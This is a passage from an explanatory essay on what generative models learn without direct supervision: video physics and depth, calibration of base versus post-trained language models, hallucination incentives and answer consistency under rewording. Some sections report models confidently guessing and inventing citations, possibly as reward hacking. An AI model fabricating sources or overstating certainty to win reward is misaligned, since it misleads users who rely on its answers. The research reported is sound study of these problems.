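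Recent video generators get near-perfect physics scores on WorldModelBench, also from 2025, which checks for five kinds of violation, such as objects passing through each other. *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 4.80 out of 5 for Google's Veo 3, 4.84 for OpenAI's Sora 2 and 5.00 for Kling 2.6. Physics scores are lower in *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), which uses more detailed questions about each clip. Sora 2 scored 0.95 out of 1 for showing the right objects but 0.69 for physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68.

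Part of the disagreement may come from how the tests treat events that never happen. *PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt in which someone turns the switch on a desk lamp and the lamp lights up. If nobody in the clip touches the switch, the clip cannot show the lamp responding wrongly. The paper found that generators often avoid physical errors in this way, and that earlier scoring methods reward it. On WorldModelBench, Kling 2.6 had a perfect physics score but scored only 1.59 out of 3 for following instructions, compared with 2.52 for Veo 3.

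Chen, Kang and colleagues wrote a checklist for each of 245 prompts before generating any videos. Each checklist lists what the clip must show and which visible signs count as physical violations. A clip passes only if it scores at least 4 out of 5 on both parts. Seedance 2.5 passed 44.2% of the time and Veo 3.1 36.2%. These pass rates don't measure physical accuracy alone, since the researchers identify failure to show the requested event as the main bottleneck.

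In *PVBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues scored physics separately from visual quality and prompt following. Seedance 2.5 scored 92.2 out of 100 for following the prompt but 30.0 for mechanics, which covers stability, forces, momentum and energy. The change between the two Wan models is more informative about progress. From version 2.1 to 2.2, scores rose from 63.4 to 68.1 for visual quality and smoothness and from 64.8 to 73.1 for following the prompt, but fell from 24.8 to 20.5 for mechanics. The fall may not be meaningful, because the software estimates motion and distance from the video and could make mistakes even on real footage. But there is no sign that mechanics improved along with appearance.

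Training constrains some physical laws more than others. Human raters penalise obvious errors, such as a cup that vanishes. Training is more likely to leave the exact speed of a ball after a collision weakly constrained, because a slightly wrong speed changes few pixels and most viewers would not notice it.

### What people can see

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested how well people recognise generated video. They showed volunteers silent five-second clips of people speaking and asked whether each was real or fake. The volunteers correctly identified 52.6% of the clips from seven recent generators, compared with 74.5% of the fakes in Celeb-DF++, which mainly contains face swaps and animated faces.

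The volunteers labelled 52.6% of the generated clips as fake but only 24.0% of the real ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Shykula and colleagues call 52.6% "barely above chance", but people who were guessing would have called real and generated clips fake equally often.

The volunteers could not tell one generator's clips from real videos. When LTX 2.3 was given the first frame of a real video to continue, they called its clips fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as they called real videos fake. Three automatic detectors separated LTX 2.3's clips from real videos with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84, so the clips differed measurably from real ones in ways the volunteers did not notice.

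The detectors could have used compression traces or flicker rather than physical errors. People talking to a camera seldom drop or collide with anything, and *DF26* does not measure physics. The *DF26* volunteers recognised only 47.5% of Veo 3.1's clips as fake, but the model passed only 36.2% of the *PhyRubric* prompts, and its Fast version had an average speed error of 57%. These tests used different prompts, but together they suggest that a generator can produce a convincing video of an ordinary scene while still getting much of the physics wrong.

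### Depth that nobody labelled

Video generators also learn physical facts they weren't scored on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, fine-tuned Wan 2.1 to estimate the depth of each part of a video. Wan's original training had no depth labels, and the fine-tuning used about 8,080 computer-generated videos. The fine-tuned model's depth estimates had an average relative error of 7.1% on three sets of real and animated scenes, compared with 6.7% for VGGT-Ω, a specialised model trained on about 3 million videos.

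Fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities, so this result alone would not show what Wan had already learned. As a control, Wang and colleagues trained the same network from random starting values, and it hardly improved. Fine-tuned versions of Wan were also about as good as specialised models at estimating which way surfaces face and how the camera moves. Although most of the fine-tuning videos showed people, the model could handle animals and robots too.

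Depth is a good candidate for an implied property. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift farther across the picture than distant ones, so a model needs something like depth to predict the frames accurately. Mistakes about depth cause errors across many pixels, so training puts much more pressure on a model to learn depth than to learn a pulse.

The same Wan 2.1 scored only 50.6 for geometric consistency in *PVBench*. Errors in a generator's videos are therefore poor evidence that it has learned nothing about the shape of a scene. Sarkar and colleagues had already cited research that found depth and surface direction represented inside image generators, and they concluded that the generators could not fully use this information to make accurate pictures. Estimating depth is also easier in one respect, because a real video already has consistent geometry, whereas a generator has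 to invent a scene and keep every line and shadow consistent. A model's knowledge of geometry may be precise enough to estimate depth but too coarse to generate a consistent scene.

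## Calibration: a mathematical prediction tested on released language models

The case that calibration is an implied property of language models is stronger than the case for depth in video generators. Part of the argument that pretraining should produce calibration is a theorem, whereas nobody has proved that a video generator needs depth to reach a low loss. Researchers have also tested the calibration prediction on dozens of released models.

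### Measuring confidence in an answer

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same definition works for a language model if there is a way to measure its confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes three ways: the probabilities the model gives to tokens, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. The three can be inconsistent. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model states the probability correctly when asked, but when it simulates the coin, its probabilities of writing "heads" or "tails" do not match that figure.

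Token probabilities work well for multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. They work badly for open questions, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure what they call semantic calibration:

1. Ask the model the same question many times. Sample at temperature 1, which means choosing each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.
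2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Take the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.
4. Check whether that group's answer is right.

A model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions on which its confidence is 70%, the largest group is right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the calibration error, which sorts questions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

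error = Σ (share of questions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model is 90% confident on 60% of the questions and gets 80% of those right, and is 50% confident on the rest and gets 50% of those right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version of this measure that does not depend on where the confidence bins begin and end.

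Calibration requires very little knowledge. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. So even calibration that no one trained for is weak evidence that the model learned the real process behind its data.

### Why overconfidence raises the loss

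The pretraining loss is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. For the model that is 70% confident but only 60% right, the average loss per question is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If it lowered its confidence to 60% and raised the probability of every other answer in proportion, the saving would be

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

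The loss is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Here, 60% confidence gives the lowest loss. Statisticians call such a loss proper because a forecaster minimises it only by giving the true frequencies.

Correcting overconfidence lowers a model's loss much more when the gap between confidence and accuracy is large. A model that is 61% confident and 60% right could lower its loss by only about 0.0002 nats per question, while one that is 99% confident and 60% right could lower it by 1.18 nats. When gaps are small, a gap one-tenth the size gives about a hundredth of the reduction. Pretraining therefore pushes strongly against large overconfidence but barely against a gap of one percentage point.

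Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short derivation that applies to any text. Let A be the set of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. The model gives A a total probability of p̂(A), while its true share of the data is p(A). Now multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s, and rescale so that all probabilities still add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is

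dL/ds = p̂(A) − p(A)

If the model gives A too much probability, the slope is positive, and making s slightly smaller reduces the loss. The slope is zero only when the two totals match. This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold. A model that gives every possible text the same probability is also calibrated in this sense, even though it has learned no language.

### From a lower loss to a calibrated model

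A missing pulse also raises a video generator's loss slightly, but the generator may still not learn to produce one. To predict calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues need a reason to think that training finds this particular correction. Their argument has three steps, some better supported than others.

**A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no simple correction would lower its loss.** Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for corrections that multiply the probability of every answer in the largest group by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, then rescale. In the worked case, the factor is about 0.64. It reduces the group's weight from 0.7 to 0.45 while the other answers keep their 0.3, and rescaling gives the group 0.45/0.75, or 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that such corrections can barely lower the loss of a nearly calibrated model.

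The prediction depends on the assumption that a base model has already made every correction that is easy to learn. This is plausible because pretraining is long and developers watch the loss closely, so any easy improvement should have been made by the end. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a related theorem by Błasiok and colleagues (2024). Roughly, if small networks can express a set of corrections, the best network of a slightly larger size will already have made all of them. But real training does not necessarily find the best network.

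**The correction is easy if the model can predict its own answers.** A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start correcting its confidence before it has written an answer. To give "Paris" less often, it should open with the word "Paris" less often, but avoiding "The" would help little because "The" could lead to any city. So at each point in the answer, the model needs to estimate how likely that answer is to end up in the largest group. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a small circuit added to the model could make the correction. They don't prove that training would find this circuit.

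These steps predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can anticipate how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing, even if it can't identify the correct one. Anticipating the distribution should be easy for a question about the capital of France and hard for a long calculation.

The prediction also covers only questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because they think its questions don't resemble that text. This restriction is reasonable, but researchers could use it to excuse almost any failure unless they decide which datasets the prediction covers before measuring calibration on them.

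### Base models that answer directly

To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used both base models and post-trained "instruct" versions. The questions came from four datasets: grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level maths problems (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models (SimpleQA).

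For each evaluation, the researchers took up to 10,000 questions and sampled 50 answers to each. Five examples in the prompt showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for maths only, written reasoning followed by an answer. A program compared the final answers to most of the maths questions, and another language model, Qwen3-14B, grouped the factual answers by meaning.

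| Model | Direct answers | Reasoning, grade-school maths | Reasoning, harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often overconfident | Underconfident | Overconfident |

Base models of every size were calibrated when they answered directly, with little difference between single-word and sentence answers. Nobody had trained them to match how often they expressed a meaning to how often it was correct.

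Using only 50 samples slightly distorts the measurement. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the larger group in 50 samples will contain about 56% of them on average, because the split is rarely exactly even. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore look a little overconfident on such questions, so this distortion probably did not produce the good results.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their explanation more directly. They added a small set of trainable parameters, called a LoRA adapter, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained the adapter to answer a question immediately, giving each answer as often as the original model would have reached it. The better the adapter could do this, the better calibrated the original model was. This is an impressive prediction because the adapter's training never used the correct answers.

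However, there were only 15 data points, and the five from written reasoning had high calibration errors and poorly matched adapters, so much of the correlation reflects the contrast already shown in the table. The most informative point is the smallest model answering in full sentences. It wrote out no reasoning, but its adapter still matched poorly and the model was miscalibrated, as the theory predicts.

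### What changes after pretraining

Preference training and reinforcement learning replace cross-entropy with objectives that are not proper scoring rules. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and each is right that often. If training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's average reward is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Its average reward would be 0.60 if it always gave the first answer. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards 100% confidence in the first answer, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

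Researchers noticed the effect before this theory existed. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) included plots showing that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became much less so after reinforcement learning. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had reported that training on human feedback harmed calibration in a similar way.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared versions of Mistral-7B from three stages of training. The first was the base model. The second had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which continues training with cross-entropy on example conversations. The third had then gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, but the comparison covers only one family of models,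 and preference training uses different data as well as a different loss.

Other evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning alone can cause the problem. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on a standard set of instructions, using ordinary cross-entropy. The models' calibration on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, became clearly worse.

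These findings conflict less than they seem to. Minimising cross-entropy on instructions should calibrate a model on similar instructions, but exam questions may be too different. Huang and colleagues treat the exam as data from outside the fine-tuning distribution, and suggest that fine-tuning makes the model's internal features less diverse. The probability a model gives to a letter in a multiple-choice test is also a different measure from the share of its sampled answers that have the same meaning. Still, Huang and colleagues' result shows that a model doesn't always stay calibrated when its developers keep using a proper loss.

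Semantic overconfidence also does not prove that post-training erased a model's information about what is uncertain. After post-training, a model's samples are closer to decisions about what to tell a user than to a forecast. Most people who ask for the capital of Australia want the most likely answer every time, not Sydney in some fraction of conversations. A model could give the same answer in all 50 samples and still state a sensible confidence when asked for one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities.

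### Why models guess

A model with perfect semantic calibration can still make confident false statements. Suppose a base model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365. It is calibrated, but each answer it gives will be a specific date stated without doubt, and on average 364 out of 365 answers will be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove that errors like this follow from calibration when facts have no pattern. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. The number of birthdays that appear once indicates how many others do not appear at all. A model could avoid these errors by saying it does not know, but it would then say so more often than its training text does, which raises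 the pretraining loss.

Post-training could still teach a model to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess.

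"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how the test will score it. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. This threshold is 50% when the penalty is 1 point and 75% when it is 3.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four models and the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those from a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. These are the average scores:

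| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with method | Penalty of 1 stated, ordinary | Penalty of 1 stated, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Judged by accuracy, the method makes every model worse. With a stated penalty for errors, it makes every model better.

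This reversal depends more on the penalty than on announcing it. When the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, the method still improved all four scores. Announcing the penalty helped the models when they answered without the method, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so they can adjust how much they guess. But they did not adjust enough, since with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the method and would have done better by never answering.

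Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model that abstains well only when the prompt includes a scoring rule would not help most of them. Training models with scoring rules that reward honest uncertainty is a separate remedy.

The paper also says that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". This refers to calibration against the pretraining text, in which people seldom admit ignorance, so a model that properly admits it differs from that text. Semantic calibration has a similar problem. If a model says "I don't know" in 45 of 50 samples, and a researcher treats this as an answer like any other, the model would look extremely overconfident for being honest, because it has 90% confidence in an answer that never matches the correct one. Measurements on post-trained models therefore have to treat abstentions separately.

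### Does the incentive cause the guessing?

The benchmark scores show that developers have a reason to prefer models that guess, but not that this preference caused the guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for evidence in invented references, which are one kind of guess. People who rate answers may prefer those with references, and they seldom check whether the references exist.

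The study used 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. Some have well-known sources, some have only obscure ones, and the rest have none. Naboulsi tested twelve models on them, all with openly available parameters, from three families and at different stages of training. He later added three more. He registered his predictions before running any model.

Invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Explicitly asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in the original three base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

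Naboulsi's most specific prediction failed. He expected that if reward had taught the models to invent sources, post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting. With all fifteen models, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. His conclusion about whether the incentive is the cause is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models have learned to give users what they ask for, so they will supply citations too, whether or not the reward favoured fake ones. They also cite more, which gives them more chances to invent something.

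The exact rates are also uncertain. A language model with web search checked the citations, and its searches became less reliable during the study, so it classified some real works as fake. But this is unlikely to account for a twelvefold increase. Establishing the cause would require training copies of one model with different rewards and comparing them.

### Miscalibration without a change of objective

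The same base model is calibrated when it answers a maths problem immediately but underconfident when it writes out its reasoning first. Its parameters and pretraining are the same in both cases, so a calibration error is not reliable evidence of the objective a model was trained on.

When Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 worked solutions to each grade-school problem, the most common answer was nearly always right, but many individual solutions reached a wrong answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the right answer appears in 60% of the samples on average and is the most common answer for 98% of questions. The model is then about 60% confident in answers that are right 98% of the time.

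By the equivalence theorem, this error means that a simple correction to the model's probabilities would lower its loss on such text. With these numbers, the reduction would be 0.42 nats per question, nearly twenty times as much as in the earlier example of overconfidence. The model did not learn this correction in training, probably because it would need to predict its final answer before working it out. So the size of a possible reduction in loss does not by itself determine whether a model will learn something. Calibrating direct answers lowers the loss only slightly, but the correction is easy and models learn it.

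This is a problem for the quantitative estimates of when a generator might learn a pulse, because they rank properties mainly by how much each reduces the loss. A pulse might be easier or harder for a network to produce than its share of the loss suggests.

Some image classifiers are severely overconfident, even though developers also train them with cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference from language models to when training stops. People who train language models usually stop before the loss on new text begins to rise. People who train classifiers often continue after the loss on new images has started to rise, because they care about the number of wrong labels, which can keep falling.

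Calibration is thus an exception to the pessimistic claim about unsupervised properties. Base models are calibrated on direct answers, even though no one scored them on calibration, because it follows from what pretraining does score. An overconfident assistant probably came from a calibrated base model, so its overconfidence doesn't show that its training never produced calibration. The most likely reason for the change is the new objective, since the reward calculation predicts overconfidence, and overconfidence appears at the expected stage in the Mistral comparison. But an assistant that reasons before answering, or that faces questions unlike its fine-tuning data, could be miscalibrated for other reasons.

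To separate these causes, researchers need to measure the same model after each stage of training, using the same questions and the same style of answer. Developers could easily publish such measurements but seldom do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks for each but no calibration results for any.

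## Consistency: repeated questioning of language models

Overconfidence raises a base model's loss, but a model can contradict itself at no cost. The pretraining loss adds up one term for each text in the training data:

L = −Σ ln p(textᵢ)

Here p(textᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to text i. No term compares the model's answers to different wordings of the same question. Training that rewards right answers doesn't compare them either, because it rewards each answer separately.

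Suppose two models answer the same two questions, each in two wordings. Model A is right on both wordings of one question and wrong on both wordings of the other. Model B is right on one wording of each. Both models have 50% accuracy, and if they are equally confident, they also have the same loss. But rewording either question changes whether B answers correctly, while A is unaffected.

The more accurate a model is, the less its answers can vary between wordings of the same question, because an answer can change only if the model is wrong on at least one wording. If a model has accuracy a on each of two wordings, the share of questions it answers differently is at most 2(1 − a). That limit is 100% of questions at 50% accuracy, 4% at 98%, and zero at 100%. A model that is always right must therefore be consistent, but a model can also be consistent by making the same mistake every time.

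Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and text is often wrong. If 40% of the people who named Australia's capital wrote "Sydney" and the rest wrote "Canberra", a perfect predictor would name Sydney in 40% of its samples, and two samples would disagree 48% of the time. If people answer careless forum posts differently from exam questions, the predictor would too. So a lower pretraining loss does not always make a model's answers more consistent.

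### Repeats, rewordings and linked questions

A model can give different answers to exactly the same prompt. Some of this variation comes from sampling, because chatbots usually choose each token partly at random. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so its answers should be identical, but in practice they sometimes differ. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked five models for a verdict on each of 100 moral scenarios three times. The verdict varied on zero to seven scenarios, depending on the model and its settings.

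Rewording tests measure whether a model's answer depends on the question's wording. Researchers can run them at temperature 0, so that differences between answers come almost entirely from the wording.

The answers to logically linked questions constrain each other. A model that recalls the values of a public statistic in two different years should also be able to tell which was higher. *Distributional Readout* predicts from the next-token objective that models will often fail at this, because the loss rewards a model for reproducing each value where it appears in text, but not for knowing how the values relate. Tests on eleven leading models confirmed the prediction. The models recalled values accurately but could not rank them reliably, though they did better when one prompt contained both values.

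### Thirteen models and many wordings

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed rewording study. The researchers tested 13 models on factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, maths problems from GSM8K, and competition maths problems from MATH-500. A language model wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original, then used two automatic checks to remove those that changed its meaning. They used deterministic decoding, equivalent to temperature 0.

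Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points between the original wording and the full set. Results on individual questions changed much more, even for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study:

| Questions | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Original result differs from the most common result | Set contains conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
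| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 14% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9% | 21% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3% | 15% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 5% | 8% |

Across models, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. Both of these maximums came from small models. On MATH-500, Qwen3 0.6B changed between right and wrong on 30 of 129 problems.

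Average accuracy hides such changes when they cancel out. Qwen3 1.7B was right on 65 of 385 TruthfulQA questions in their original wording. When each question was scored by the model's most common result across wordings, 22 of those 65 became wrong and 22 others became right, so its accuracy stayed the same.

On factual questions, Faghih and colleagues count "not attempted" as a separate result. Qwen3 1.7B had conflicting results on 47% of SimpleQA sets, but nearly all the conflict was between a wrong answer and no answer. Only about 2% of the questions got a right answer on some wordings and not on others. The model behaved inconsistently, but it had almost no correct knowledge to retrieve.

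Flawed paraphrases could also inflate the figures. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of the pairs they examined, depending on the dataset. If 5% of paraphrases changed the meaning, about a third of sets of eight would contain at least one that did (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). A single bad paraphrase can create a conflict, but it seldom changes the most common result. When Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a second judge of meaning on GSM8K, GPT-4.1's original result differed from its most common one on 2.0% of problems, down from 3.1%. The share for GPT-3.5 stayed at about 13%. Comparing the original result with the most common one is therefore the more reliable of the two measures.

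### Rewording outside question answering

Models that score robot videos can also change their scores when only the wording of the goal changes. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, gave models a video of a robot and a description of its goal, and asked for a score from 1 (failure) to 5 (success). They counted a contradiction if the same video got 1 or 2 with one description and 4 or 5 with another. GPT-5.1 gave contradictory scores on 15% of videos when the descriptions differed in word choice, 20% when they differed in sentence structure, and 30% when some named the action and others the desired result.

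Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about as accurate as GPT-5.1 on this task but contradicted itself on only 5% to 16% of videos. Like models A and B, the two differed greatly in consistency despite their similar accuracy. Two small models trained specifically to score robot videos had less than half of GPT-5.1's average error and contradicted themselves on 3% to 11% of videos, which fits the idea that being right tends to make a model consistent.

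Madur found much less inconsistency. The moral scenarios included ten pairs that described the same situation in different words, and each of the five models gave both descriptions the same verdict in nine or ten of the pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. The result also conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to, because a set of nine wordings has many more chances to contain a disagreement than a pair does. In Faghih and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1's results differed between two randomly chosen wordings of a question only 3% to 14% of the time.

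### Right on one wording or right on all

Faghih and colleagues use two bounds to describe a model's knowledge. The upper bound is the share of questions the model answers correctly in at least one wording, and the lower bound is the share it answers correctly in every wording.

Suppose a model answers four questions in three wordings each:

| Question | Wordings answered correctly | Right on at least one | Right on all |
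|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | No | No |
| Score | 50% | 75% | 25% |

GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording, 49.2% in at least one wording and 25.0% in every wording. Faghih and colleagues treat the upper bound, 49.2%, as an estimate of latent knowledge, meaning what a model knows but may fail to retrieve. They argue that lucky guesses are rare because most questions have too many possible answers. For example, a model asked for the capital of France could name thousands of cities.

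This works for blind guesses but not for informed ones. If a model has narrowed an answer down to ten equally plausible years and guesses independently for each of nine wordings, it will be right at least once 61% of the time. The upper bound also rises and the lower bound falls as researchers add wordings, so the gap between the bounds depends partly on how many wordings they use.

Faghih and colleagues tried to recover the latent knowledge by telling models to paraphrase each question before answering it, with mixed results. On a sample of SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's share of right answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong ones, which looks like better retrieval. GPT-3.5 mostly just guessed more often, as its right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

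### Easy questions with sixteen chances to fail

SimpleQA questions are hard, so a model may not know the answers. *Humanity's First Exam* avoids this problem by using tasks that most people can do, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule for rearranging letters. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, and more than half the families use images. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of four people solved its original question. People answered the remaining questions correctly 90.8% of the time without tools.

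The researchers kept original questions and variants only if at least one model had got them wrong, so the scores cannot show how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Unlike a paraphrase, a variant might change the objects in a picture or the name of a character, and the right answer can change too.

Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four tries at each of the four questions would all be right. This is a strict standard, because if a model is right on five of its six tries at a question, the chance that four of the six chosen at random are all right is only one in three.

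The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and met the sixteen-try standard on an average of 86% of families. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would meet the standard only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% on four tries at the same question, so its results hardly varied between runs. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong.

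Failing one question barely predicted failing the others in its family. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions. Kelly and colleagues conclude that these models rarely lack the underlying ability. Their conclusion is convincing for broad abilities such as counting, but a model could still lack something narrower. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got it wrong on 78 of 108 tries but made only 11 errors on the other three questions combined. Random lapses would not produce such agreement between models, so that variant probably contains a difficulty the other three do not. Partly hidden objects are one recurring source of errors.

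Extra reasoning before answering helped to separate two kinds of failure. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's sixteen-try score from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. The model evidently had the ability to do the text tasks and sometimes made a slip, whereas reasoning cannot help much with a visual task if the model misread the picture.

### Errors predicted from the training objective

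Kelly and colleagues started from errors that people had already noticed, whereas *Embers of autoregression* (2023) used the training objective to work out which tasks should be hard. It predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on equally simple but rare ones. It also predicted better performance when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if only one answer is correct.

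The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well an output fits the input, and the second is how common the output is in general. Suppose a model is decoding a secret message and reads the letters imperfectly, so that it judges the right sentence to fit 20 times as well as a rival. If the rival is 100 times as common in text, the rival comes out five times as probable. If the model could read the letters perfectly, the rival would not fit at all, and how common it is would not matter. The paper assumes only that models' errors should resemble the results of this calculation, not that models carry it out.

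In one test, GPT-4 had to decode sentences written in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. The researchers took 100 sentences from news stories, made less likely versions by replacing some words, and made very unlikely ones by shuffling the words of those versions. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", which was then shuffled. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse the order of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. Some errors replaced unlikely text with likelier text, as when GPT-4 decoded the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

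How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 was much better at a shift of 13 places than a shift of two. The 13-place shift is about 60 times as common online because people use it to hide spoilers. Moving letters back a fixed number of places works equally well for any shift and any sentence, so these gaps show that GPT-4 did not reliably apply that rule, though it may have been able to. The paper claims only that some cases are harder for language models than others.

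A year later, the same researchers tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model also generally used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. It did mostly as well on rare tasks as on common ones, except when the tasks were made harder. For example, it sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into alphabetical order, but it did worse at reverse order when all the words began with the same letter.

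There is less evidence from later models. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded every English text with a shift of three, the well-known Caesar cipher, but only 80% with a shift of six and 68% with a shift of nine. No published study appears to have repeated the original tests on the leading models of late 2026, which may well decode all these sentences correctly. If so, testing whether models make more errors when the correct answer is unlikely would require harder tasks, on which these models still make errors.

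*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) measures small models' preferences more directly by asking them which of the 26 alphabet shifts produced a string of random letters. Since no shift turns the string into English, all 26 are equally plausible, and any consistent preference among them must come from the model.

### Missing knowledge, unreliable retrieval or likely text

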